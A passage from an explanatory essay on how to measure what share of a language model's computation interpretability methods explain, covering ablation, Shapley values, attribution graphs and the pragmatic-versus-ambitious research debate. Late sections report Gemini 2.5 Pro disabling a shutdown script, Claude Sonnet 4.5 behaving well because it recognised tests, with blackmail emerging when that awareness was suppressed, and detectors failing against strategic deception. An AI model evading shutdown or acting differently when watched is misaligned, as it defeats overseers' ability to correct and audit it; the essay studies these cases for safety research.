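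They then gradually changed the main neurons' signal and observed the parts downstream. Many of these parts normally oppose the main neurons' effect, and oppose it less as the signal weakens. An experimenter who simply deletes the main neurons may mistake the loss of this opposition for downstream parts compensating for the deletion.

In a simplified example, a main part adds 10 points to the right answer's score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 4, for a total of 6. Removing the main part also stops the counterweight from subtracting anything, so the score falls by 6, or 100% of the total. Removing only the counterweight raises the score by 4, to 10, so its share is −67%. The two shares sum to 33%, and the main part alone produces 167% of the total.

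Of the 81 downstream units that the main neurons could affect, 52 were counterweights and 16 pushed in the same direction as the main neurons. These proportions may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose output promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsity. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also fitted the counterweight pattern. But other tasks may have backups that do switch on, and an earlier study that Ahmad and colleagues cite concluded that the phenomenon probably has no single cause. The loss from removing a part is a poor measure of what the part contributes under either mechanism, so the difference between them matters little for a percentage.

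### Bricks and mortar

Biologists have had a similar debate about how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from environment. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argued that the question has no answer when causes interact. If two men each lay bricks, you can measure their contributions to the wall by counting bricks. But if one man lays all the bricks and the other prepares the mortar, you can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of brick and mortar.

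The usual workaround is analysis of variance, which divides a trait's variation across a population rather than the trait itself. For example, it estimates how much people's heights differ because their genes differ. Lewontin objected that this is a different question, and that the answer depends on which genes and environments are common in the population.

An AND gate shows the effect. Suppose a network outputs 1 when features A and B are both active and 0 otherwise, and the features occur independently. If each is active on half of the inputs, the output is 1 on a quarter of them, so its variance is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. Knowing only A, you would expect an average output of 0.5 when A is active and 0 when it isn't. Those two averages have a variance of 0.0625, a third of the total, and that is A's share. Now leave the network alone and use text in which B is active 90% of the time:

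| | A | B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B active on half of the inputs | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| B active on 90% of the inputs | 82% | 9% | 9% |

Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance, as Lewontin also pointed out. If B is always active, it no longer varies, but the variance of the output rises from 0.19 to 0.25.

Lewontin made an exception for causes that add, where changing one has the same effect regardless of the other. Researchers can then estimate each cause's effect from any population, because the effect is fixed. But its share of the variance still depends on the population. If the output were A plus B, each feature would always add 1, yet A's share of the variance would be 50% on the first text and 74% on the second. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) goes further, arguing that the method is badly suited to comparing causes even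 across a population.

Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, begins with a case where the question makes sense, whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can calculate the gravitational force from the masses and the electrical force from the charges, then compare the two. They need only the relevant laws and the facts about this particle. By contrast, you can't use analysis of variance to learn about an individual without comparing it with others.

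If gravity pulls on an object with 6 newtons and an electric force pulls in the same direction with 4, their shares of the net force are 60% and 40%. If they pull in opposite directions, the net force is 2 newtons and the shares are 300% and −200%. So even when contributions add exactly, they may not make sense as percentages of the total. This matters for language models because they contain many parts with opposing effects.

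Some of a transformer's computation does divide into parts that add up. In the tiny model that Turner and colleagues studied, the score for each possible next token is the exact sum of contributions from the direct path, attention and the MLP. For ACETYLCHOLINE, the direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION", while all three give a fairly high score to the right token, "E". Researchers can say exactly how much each path added to the score of "E", but the probability of "E" also depends on the total scores of the other tokens. There is no obvious way to split the credit for the final choice among three paths that each scored another token higher.

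### Shapley values

Game theory offers a reply to all this. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players whose contributions interact. Applied to a network, the players are its parts and the payoff is its performance. Start with every part ablated, restore the parts one at a time in a random order, and record how much each one improves performance when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders:

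$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, $S$ is the set of parts restored before part $i$, and $v(S)$ is the performance with only the parts in $S$ working.

If either pathway is enough on its own, the one added first gets all the credit. Each is first in half of the orders, so each gets 50%. If the network needs both, the one added second gets all the credit, and each again gets 50%. The shares now add up to 100% in both cases. In the counterweight example, the main part gets 8 points and the counterweight gets −2, which add up to the correct total of 6.

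Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- The shares sum to the total payoff.
- Two parts that make the same difference in every combination get the same share.
- A part that never makes any difference gets nothing.
- If the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, such as performance on two tasks, each part's share is the sum of its shares for the two.

These seem like reasonable requirements for a percentage of computation, and the proof leaves no further choice once you have a list of parts and a payoff. But the result depends on the list. Suppose pathway A runs through two layers, and researchers split it by layer into A1 and A2 instead of treating it as one part. The network hasn't changed, and the pathway works only if both parts are present.

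Take the case where either pathway is enough. With three parts, there are six equally likely orders. B gets the credit unless A1 and A2 have both arrived before it, which happens in two of the six, so B gets 67%. A1 gets the credit only in the order A2, A1, B, and A2 only in the order A1, A2, B, so together they get 33%. If the network needs both pathways, then it needs all three parts, and each gets a third:

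| | A as one part | A as two parts | A as ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either pathway is enough | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| The network needs both | 50% | 67% | 91% |

A researcher who understood A and not B could therefore report anything from 9% to 91% by dividing A differently. One could prevent this by splitting the credit first between pathways and then within each one, but that requires knowing in advance which parts belong together. If the same attention head takes part in many behaviours, there may be no single correct grouping.

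Shapley values also depend on the choice of ablation, since $v(S)$ changes with what replaces the missing parts. Computing them exactly for GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads would require testing about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations of heads, though researchers can estimate the averages from a random sample of orders.

Shapley values also don't distinguish a backup from a necessary partner. A gets 50% in both cases, but disabling it would have no effect in the first and would destroy the behaviour in the second. When the parts' effects simply add, splitting one part into two leaves the combined share unchanged, and a part's Shapley value equals the effect measured by removing it or by testing it alone.

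## Does the level of detail change the answer?

You can explain any output of a network by writing down every multiplication and addition that produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the straightforward explanation. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, it is a trace of the computation $f(x)$, which is also a formal proof that $f(x) = y$. The trace scores 100% on variance explained, loss recovered and behavioural agreement, because it contains every activation and output.

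GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, so its trace for one token contains roughly 250 million operations. Someone who read one operation per second without a break would finish in about eight years. They would then know how the model arrived at its probabilities for that token, but nobody counts this as understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such explanations neither concise nor illuminating, and want explanations in terms of the features the network learned.

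They also define a stricter kind of faithfulness than matching outputs, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the network's activations at every layer. The trace passes that test too, so ruling it out requires another criterion. In an appendix, they suggest a limit on size. An explanation that people can understand should grow more slowly than the number of parameters, and it shouldn't get longer as the number of inputs grows. The trace fails both conditions because its length is proportional to the number of parameters and each new input needs a new trace.

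Description length already accounts for an explanation's size, but the other measures of fidelity need to be reported with a second number for the explanation's size or readability.

### One graph at four sizes

Ameisen and colleagues give both numbers for one attribution graph, built from the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so they prune it. They rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the most influential ones until these account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default, then prune the connections in a similar way. When they recalculate completeness (the share of inputs that don't come from errors, weighted by influence), they count every removed node as an error.

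| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness | Points gained per added node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

The score ranges from 58% to 87% across the rows, even though the model, prompt and transcoder are the same in each. A node added in the last step adds about a tenth as much to the score as one added in the first, but the decline is gradual, so there seems to be no natural place to stop. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by hand and that the choice is arbitrary. They wanted to keep the important paths and still have a graph that a person could read.

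Node count and completeness are more useful together than either is alone. Suppose another method produced a 100-node graph of the same prompt with a completeness of 0.75. That is higher than the default graph's 0.70, but judging from the table, the original method would reach about 0.78 with 100 nodes, so the other method is slightly worse at that size.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that one also has to choose a metric for precision. Here the metric is influence in the graph. Ranking the nodes by the effect of ablating them could well keep a different 55 nodes.

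### From 55 nodes to a few boxes

A graph of 55 nodes is still hard to follow, so the researchers group the nodes. In another example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, it only matters that the word starts with D, and all three features promote the same later features, so the researchers draw them as one box, called a supernode.

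They group the features by hand because none of the automatic clustering methods they tried gave them all the groups they needed. Sometimes they group features that are active in similar contexts, and sometimes features with similar effects or connections, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They describe the process as inherently somewhat subjective. For example, a group labelled with the name Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

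Grouping can change a score even when it removes nothing. The invented graph in the section on whether the measures agree had two features, a completeness of 82% and a replacement score of 60%. Merge the two features into one group, which then supplies 0.9 of the output's input. A third of what enters the group from outside comes from errors, so completeness is now

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{1 + 0.9} = \frac{1.5}{1.9} = 79\%$$

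The replacement score is still $0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 60\%$, because merging the features doesn't change how much of the influence starts at the tokens.

The diagrams' omissions matter more than this. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that future work could separate the interesting parts of a graph from the "boring" ones by comparing related prompts and ignoring the features that appear in all of them. For now they do not score the diagrams, so a completeness of 0.70 describes a graph with 55 nodes, not the much smaller diagram that most readers look at.

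The labels on the boxes lose detail as well. A graph's scores use the exact value of each feature, but a reader sees only a short description, and the researchers say their descriptions are typically much too coarse to predict exactly when a feature is active. For addition, they could check this by plotting each feature's activity on every problem from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. Based on ordinary text, they had thought one feature represented sums that end in 5. The plot showed that it was active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, so it would be inactive for a problem such as 17 + 28, whose answer also ends in 5.

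### Features that split

The share of features that somebody has understood depends on the size of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, because each feature was active on only some of the prompts. Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew.

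This is known as feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) cites an early example from two SAEs. The smaller one had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

Suppose you understand 50 of the 100 features in a small dictionary. In a larger dictionary, each of your 50 features splits into three and the others stay whole. If you recognise all the new ones, you now understand 150 of 200, or 75%. If the features you don't understand split instead, you understand 50 of 200, or 25%. In both cases, you know as much about the network as before. But your features might split in ways you had never noticed. For example, someone who knew only a "base64" feature might not expect a separate feature for digits. It's then unclear whether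 the new features count as understood.

We could avoid the problem by finding the right dictionary. The paper calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning they don't break down further. To test whether SAE features are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's features. The meta-SAE often rebuilt a feature as a combination of a few simpler ones, especially when the first SAE was large. These simpler features resembled those of smaller SAEs.

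A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily bring researchers closer to the smallest parts. A feature for digits in base64 is narrower than a feature for base64, but it might be a combination of "base64" and "digit". It counts as one unit if you divide the inputs into finer cases, but as two if you divide the features into simpler ones.

Ameisen and colleagues note that a smaller transcoder might give features at a more useful level of detail but would capture less of the computation. They expect a solution to need dictionaries that contain both general and specific features. Such a dictionary would contain "base64" as well as its three specific versions, so a simple count would include the same knowledge twice.

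### Two hundred neurons

Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons seemed to be poor units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this belief on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They used four sentence patterns, some of which put other words between the subject and verb. For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 more to test it. Each pair had one sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject.

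They estimated how much each unit contributed to the gap between the logits of the two verb forms, and built circuits from the units with the highest estimates. They then tested each circuit in two ways. Replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations should leave the gap unchanged. Replacing only the circuit should shrink the gap to what it would be with everything replaced. They call the score on the second test completeness. Its best value is 0, so it isn't comparable with the completeness of an attribution graph, for which the best value is 1.

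The size of the circuit depended heavily on what counted as a neuron and on the method of estimating contributions. Each neuron in an MLP computes one number, and a final matrix mixes these numbers into the MLP's output. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of that output as neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the numbers before the final matrix, the circuits were about 100 times smaller, though circuits made of SAE features still needed somewhat fewer units. With a new method of estimating contributions, the neuron circuits were as sparse as the SAE circuits, and around 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests.

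A circuit can therefore shrink a hundredfold without any change in the model or the task. Even the same number of units can be a different share of the total, depending on the type of unit. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, while SAEs as wide as those Arora and colleagues used would have about 1.05 million features across its 32 layers. A circuit of 200 units would contain 0.04% of the neurons or 0.02% of the features.

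Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on all of their metrics. The two results may be compatible because the comparisons differed. Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and set a neuron to zero whenever its activation was below a threshold, whatever its role. Arora and colleagues selected neurons for their contribution to a single choice between two verb forms, and compared them with SAEs rather than cross-layer transcoders. A few hundred neurons may be enough for one grammatical choice even if neurons are a bad basis for replacing the whole model.

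A short list of neurons can still be hard to understand, since one neuron may need a longer description than one feature. But Arora and colleagues did find some neurons they could interpret. On questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city, they found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by steering them.

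### Marr's three levels

Neurons, features and groups of features differ in how finely they divide the network. The neuroscientist David Marr made a different distinction, between three kinds of question about a system that processes information. For the network that adds modulo 113, they are:

| Level | Question | Answer for this network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | The sum of two numbers, modulo 113 |
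| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Clock, Pizza or some other method |
| Implementation | What carries out those steps? | Matrix multiplications with these weights, on a chip |

Marr's levels have become a common way to organise research on language models. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses them to match methods from cognitive science to questions about the models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to sort methods for explaining models. It describes the explanations so far as partial and limited to fairly simple processes.

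A complete account at one level of detail can explain almost nothing at another. The rule `(a+b)%113` completely specifies what the network computes, but not whether it uses the Clock or Pizza method. The trace and the weights fully determine the method but don't make it obvious, so you could have a complete record of the arithmetic without noticing that the network was adding.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about physics, where it isn't generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. A more direct precedent comes from neuroscience, where some researchers hoped that mapping the brain's connections in the finest detail would lead to explanations of its abilities. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, cite the verdict that such efforts "overpromised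 and underdelivered". One reason they give is that parts of the brain rarely correspond one-to-one with steps in an algorithm.

A single figure averaged over the levels can be high before anyone has done any interpretability research. The designers of the addition network chose its task, so they know the computational level from the start, and they have all the weights. Even if they know nothing about its algorithm, the average is 67%.

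Researchers also disagree about which level a result belongs to. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) places mechanistic interpretability at the implementation level, citing work on modular arithmetic as an example. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers already know essentially everything formal about that level, but lack algorithmic and computational explanations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that networks with different circuits for modular addition share a single, more abstract algorithm, which it places at the computational level.

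That last finding affects how many networks an explanation covers. A description of one Clock network's circuit doesn't cover a Pizza network. A description of the algorithm they share covers both, but it explains less of each network because it omits their differences.

### Gaps and abstractions

Vilas and colleagues point out that an explanation can be complete at one level of abstraction while ignoring details at others. For example, researchers have explained fact retrieval in language models by describing what attention and MLP modules do, without mentioning individual neurons. Vilas and colleagues distinguish levels of abstraction from Marr's levels, since descriptions of neurons, circuits and whole modules all belong to Marr's implementation level.

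A gap is a different kind of omission. Many studies find a component that affects a behaviour but never specify what the component does. Vilas and colleagues consider such mechanisms incomplete at any level, and warn that they can create a false sense of understanding. They cite a study in which researchers located middle MLP layers that seemed to hold a model's factual knowledge, but changing those layers did not reliably edit the facts. The layers mattered, but the researchers may have misidentified their role.

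Ideally, a coverage measure would lower an explanation's score for missing part of the computation, but not for describing it in less detail. Most measures in use can't distinguish the two. A circuit recovers the same share of the loss whether researchers know what each part does or only which parts it contains. A module-level account that mentions no neurons scores zero if the measure counts neurons. Causal scrubbing comes closer to the ideal because it tests a claim about what each part does, whether that part is a neuron or a whole layer.

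### Do more details make a better explanation?

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about omitted detail. Carl Craver and David Kaplan defend a norm of completeness for mechanistic explanations. They claim that, other things being equal, an explanation is better the more *relevant* details it includes, and that an ideal one would contain all the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon and no others. On this view, the arithmetic trace is a bad explanation because so little of it matters to any particular question.

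According to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to leave details out. Leaving them out makes an explanation easier to use but doesn't make it explain more.

Their opponents think that leaving out details can improve the explanation itself. If a square peg won't go through a round hole of the same width, its shape explains why. Adding the position of every atom in the peg would obscure the fact that the atoms could have been arranged in countless other ways with the same result. In the same way, showing the three separate features for "Digital" as a single box makes it clearer that the model needs only the first letter.

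One way to reconcile the two sides is to hold that more information always improves an explanation, but that removing a detail sometimes adds information. For example, "if the word begins with D, the model writes D" has fewer details than "if the word is capitalised and begins with D, the model writes D", but it gives more information because it covers more cases. The shorter statement is better only if it's true. When researchers merge three features, they are claiming that the differences between them don't matter, and they need to test that claim by swapping one feature for another.

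The completeness norm has an advantage for a percentage because it defines the whole as all the relevant factors. Craver and Kaplan make relevance depend on a contrast between what happened and a particular alternative. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found help to explain why Llama writes "are" rather than "is", but they may not explain why it writes a verb at all. The features that recognise a maths problem are relevant to why the model answers with a number rather than a word, but perhaps not to why it answers 95 rather than 96. A diagram explaining the second contrast could therefore omit them without being incomplete.

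The norm still needs a rule for how much difference a factor must make to count as relevant. In a language model, nearly every weight slightly changes the gap between two logits. If all such factors are relevant, the ideal explanation is nearly as long as the trace. Critics have made the related objection that each part of a mechanism has parts of its own, which are presumably relevant too. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) replies for mechanistic explanation in general that the hierarchy of parts stops where a discipline treats the components as unproblematic, and that practical considerations and people's interests determine where that point is.

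If the level of detail changes the answer, researchers have to choose a level, just as they chose the pruning threshold. For the acronym prompt, keeping 70% of the influence leaves 27 relevant nodes, and keeping 95% leaves 236. An explanation that covers those 27 nodes is complete at the 70% threshold but covers only 11% of the relevant nodes at the 95% threshold.

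## Does the purpose of the explanation change the answer?

An engineer who wants a model to stop refusing harmless requests can ignore most of what the model computes, so a given explanation might be good enough for that purpose. The same explanation might be useless to an auditor who has to show that the model never helps anyone build a weapon, because the auditor can ignore very little of the computation.

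### One explanation, four purposes

Suppose an explanation reproduces a language model's outputs perfectly except for one behaviour. On one token in ten million, a certain phrase leads the model to write a security hole into someone's code, where the explanation predicts ordinary code. Missing the behaviour costs 5 nats each time, so the average loss rises by

$$5 \times 10^{-7} \text{ nats.}$$

If the baseline is 5 nats worse than the original model, loss recovered is 99.99999%. A score rounded to a tenth of a percentage point would stay at 100.0% until about 5,000 such behaviours were missing from the explanation. Yet a model that wrote a trillion tokens a day would show each one 100,000 times.

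How much this omission matters depends on what the explanation is for:

| Purpose | What to measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's ordinary outputs | Agreement on the text the model will meet | 99.99999% |
| Correct some other fault | How much of the fault a repair removes, and what else it changes | The omission makes no difference |
| Find hidden behaviour | Share of hidden behaviours found | 0% |
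| Guarantee that the model never does this | Whether the argument covers every input | No guarantee |

When an explanation is used to predict a model's behaviour, an error matters in proportion to how often it occurs and how much harm a wrong prediction does. Behavioural agreement suits this purpose well, as long as the test text resembles the text the model will process in use.

When the purpose is to repair a model, errors in the explanation matter if they hide the cause of the fault or make the repair damage something else. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method that removes a concept, such as biological toxins, from a model. It uses an SAE to find features for the concept, finds the columns of an MLP's output matrix that activate those features, and rewrites the columns to make the features' strengths negative. The model's accuracy on the concept fell nearly to chance, while its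 general abilities remained. The method didn't require understanding the SAE's other features, but the SAE's reconstruction errors could have damaged the rewritten columns.

When the purpose is to find hidden behaviour, a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm, because people can investigate an alarm. Researchers can test for misses by planting behaviours in a model and counting how many other people find. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes a similar exercise at Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive. One team gave a model a flaw, and several of the teams that looked for it found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. If investigators found 30 out of 30 planted flaws, you could be 95% confident that they would find at least 90% of flaws of the same kind, but naturally occurring flaws might be of a different kind.

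To guarantee how a model behaves, we have to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, as compact proofs do. The guarantee also has to cover the behaviour we care about. A proof that the model behaves well on 99.99999% of tokens would still allow it to behave badly on the rest.

To keep using loss recovered, the auditor would need a test text that calls for the behaviour, and writing one requires already knowing the phrase the audit is meant to find. If half the tokens in such a text called for the behaviour, and the baseline were 5 nats worse on those tokens too, the explanation's score would fall to 50%.

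### High scores that miss what matters

It is hard to find clear published cases where a high-scoring explanation left out a dangerous behaviour, partly because people notice the omission only if they discover the behaviour another way. The malware request with scrambled spelling comes close, because a transcoder that worked well enough on many other prompts failed on it.

This worry appeared earlier in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue between researchers. One participant fears that someone who explains 90% of a model's performance may explain only things that were never a safety concern. They roughly estimate, without having double-checked, that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance degrades that performance to the level of GPT-3.5, so they want explanations to cover about 99%.

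Another participant doubted that an explanation had to score so high. They thought much of the safety-relevant difference between the two models comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. That seems plausible, but it is also a reason to distrust the percentage. If so, an explanation that scores 98% could include all of those places or none, and testing them directly would be more useful than raising the score to 99%.

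They also discussed counting only the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Suppose GPT-2 is already 90% of the way from the original baseline to GPT-4. An explanation that scored 98% on the old scale would score $(98 - 90)/(100 - 90) = 80\%$ on the new one, and one that scored 90% would score zero. Setting zero at GPT-2's level suits someone worried only about what GPT-4 can do and GPT-2 can't. But it is the same measurement on a different scale, as one participant pointed out, so it still doesn't show which behaviours are missing.

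### One direction that was enough

The evidence is better for the opposite case, in which researchers understand very little of a model but can still do something useful. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, and it chose the most ethical action to pass.

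Anthropic's researchers got a direction for this awareness by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. SAEs, which had taken years of work and contain a very large number of features, did no better. One direction is a tiny share of what Sonnet computes, and the researchers' understanding of the model was very incomplete.

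The 8% might not be real, because the direction might have included some concept related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's researchers don't think this happened, but they consider it important to check. Choosing the right direction was also hard. Several directions completely stopped the model from saying that it was in a test, but didn't bring out the blackmail that others did. A measure of how often the model mentions being tested would give all of these directions the same perfect score. The researchers also couldn't pick the direction that produced the most misbehaviour, because they were trying to find out how much there was.

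In another case, Google DeepMind's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems on a computer that would shut down before the model could finish them. Sometimes Gemini disabled the shutdown script. The team read the reasoning Gemini wrote out as it worked and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. The team had explained and corrected the fault without looking inside the model, so the share of its internal computation they had explained was zero.

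### Two research programmes

Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete account of how a model works, from pragmatic interpretability, which aims for whatever is most likely to make future models safe. Ambitious work needs measures of how much remains unexplained, while pragmatic researchers judge a method by how well it does on tasks such as finding a planted goal.

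Amodei's aims fall somewhere between the two. In the long run he wants a "brain scan" that has a high probability of catching a wide range of problems, and he gives Anthropic's goal as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is a coverage measure whose whole is the model's problems, not its computation. The two can be far apart. Anthropic had found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the features cover at most about 3% of them. If those features were a random 3%, they would include the feature for a problem that involved only one feature 3% of the time. For a problem that involved 100 features, the chance that they included at least one would be

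$$1 - 0.97^{100} = 95\%.$$

The real figure is probably lower for rare behaviours, because SAEs tend to learn common features first. Somebody would also have to notice the feature and realise what it meant.

A percentage target can be ambiguous in the same way. According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in July 2025, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. If the method always misses the same 10% of concepts, watching the model for longer won't help an auditor find them. The method misses each of the other concepts a tenth of the time, so the chance of missing any given one on five independent occasions is 1 in 100,000.

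### The case for judging by tasks

Nanda's team once aimed to reverse-engineer models completely, but that is no longer its main goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for tying research to tasks with objective results that bear on a concrete safety goal.

The team's best argument comes from its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It found designs with lower reconstruction error, but could not say how low the error needed to be or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned more from experiments on tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and the prediction was mostly wrong. But SAEs were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team now thinks even ambitious work should be judged by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

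Success on a task may not carry over to the real goal. The team's own example is a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector would do very well on a test full of explicit admissions but fail against strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the change of direction, objects that the team never explains how a researcher would notice that a task had stopped tracking the goal. The team does advise researchers to keep looking for ways their tasks could mislead them, which is good advice but works best against failures that somebody can already imagine.

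### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues instead for deeper understanding, because people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. He compares working without that understanding to fixing broken software by switching settings until it runs again. He also expects the most advanced future systems to look very different from current models, and thinks deeper understanding is more likely to apply to them.

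Gao admits that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. Two of his preferred tests are causal scrubbing and replacing a feature's activations with those predicted from its description. He says every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest versions of such tests. Researchers therefore use weaker versions for now and tighten them as methods improve.

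There has been progress on the weaker versions. The 2022 circuit for IOI used over 1,500 channels, spread across more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, on a slightly stricter test. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they trained their models to be easy to interpret. Still, researchers can know something about a model even if they score zero on the strictest test.

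A critical commenter on Gao's post thinks full understanding is unattainable because a model contains too much detail about the world for any person to hold in mind. Taking one question at a time doesn't fully solve this, because to be certain of an answer, you'd have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter sees little reason to call the project ambitious if you settle for an answer that is merely robust.

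Another commenter defended Gao by pointing out a weakness of the pragmatic approach. If developers use a warning sign inside a model to decide how to train it, they also reward models in which the sign is hidden. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and would give developers a better chance of fixing the problem behind the sign.

The critic's argument is strong against anyone who wants a guarantee, but it matters much less for a repair that researchers can test directly. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend ambitious interpretability for guaranteeing the absence of harmful behaviour in the long term, and pragmatic interpretability for immediate safety measures. The two sides want different measures partly because they want explanations for different purposes.

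### Explanations as answers to questions

Philosophers have a similar dispute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as a kind of scientific realism that aims to discover the one true algorithm behind a model's behaviour. The paper takes a pragmatic view instead, treating explanations as models that help people predict and control things. It cites the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question.

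For van Fraassen, a why-question has three parts: the fact to explain, a set of alternatives to contrast it with, and a standard for what counts as a relevant answer. The same words can therefore express different questions. One example is "Why did Sonnet 4.5 behave well on the test?" If the contrast is with how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, its awareness of being tested is a good answer. But that awareness explains almost nothing about why the rate without it was 8% rather than 0% or 50%.

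This view allows that there are facts about how the network works, and that a fuller account of them would answer more questions. So perhaps coverage could be the share of questions that an explanation answers correctly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a related proposal, to judge a representation partly by the questions about interventions that it lets researchers answer. But somebody has to choose the list of questions, and the score depends on that choice. An explanation that correctly predicts the results of 60 interventions out of 100 scores 60%. If another 100 interventions are added that it can easily predict, it scores 80%.

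### Several virtues and no total

*Evaluating Explanations* takes another approach, the Explanatory Virtues Framework, which compares two explanations on separate qualities drawn from the philosophy of science to decide which one researchers should prefer. Accuracy is the probability an explanation assigns to the data it was built on, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to later data. The framework treats usefulness on practical tasks, the main test for pragmatic researchers, as one kind of fruitfulness. Simplicity has three versions, based on the number of entities in the explanation, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it.

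The framework also divides the logarithm of accuracy into two parts:

$$\ln P(x \mid E) = \underbrace{\sum_i \ln P(x_i \mid E)}_{\text{descriptiveness}} + \underbrace{\ln \frac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}}_{\text{co-explanation}}$$

Here $E$ is the explanation, $x$ is all the data and $x_i$ is one observation. Descriptiveness measures how well the explanation predicts each observation separately, and co-explanation measures how much connecting the observations improves the prediction.

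Suppose a model answers yes to two questions. According to one explanation, each answer had a 70% chance of being yes, independently of the other. According to a second, the two answers always match, and are equally likely to be yes or no:

| | Accuracy | Descriptiveness | Co-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 0.49 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Matching answers | 0.50 | −1.39 | 0.69 |

The two explanations are almost equally accurate. The first would have been better for predicting one answer with no other information, because it gave the correct answer a probability of 70% instead of 50%. The second would have been better for predicting one answer when you already knew the other, because it made the remaining answer certain.

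One quality in the framework does combine two others. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

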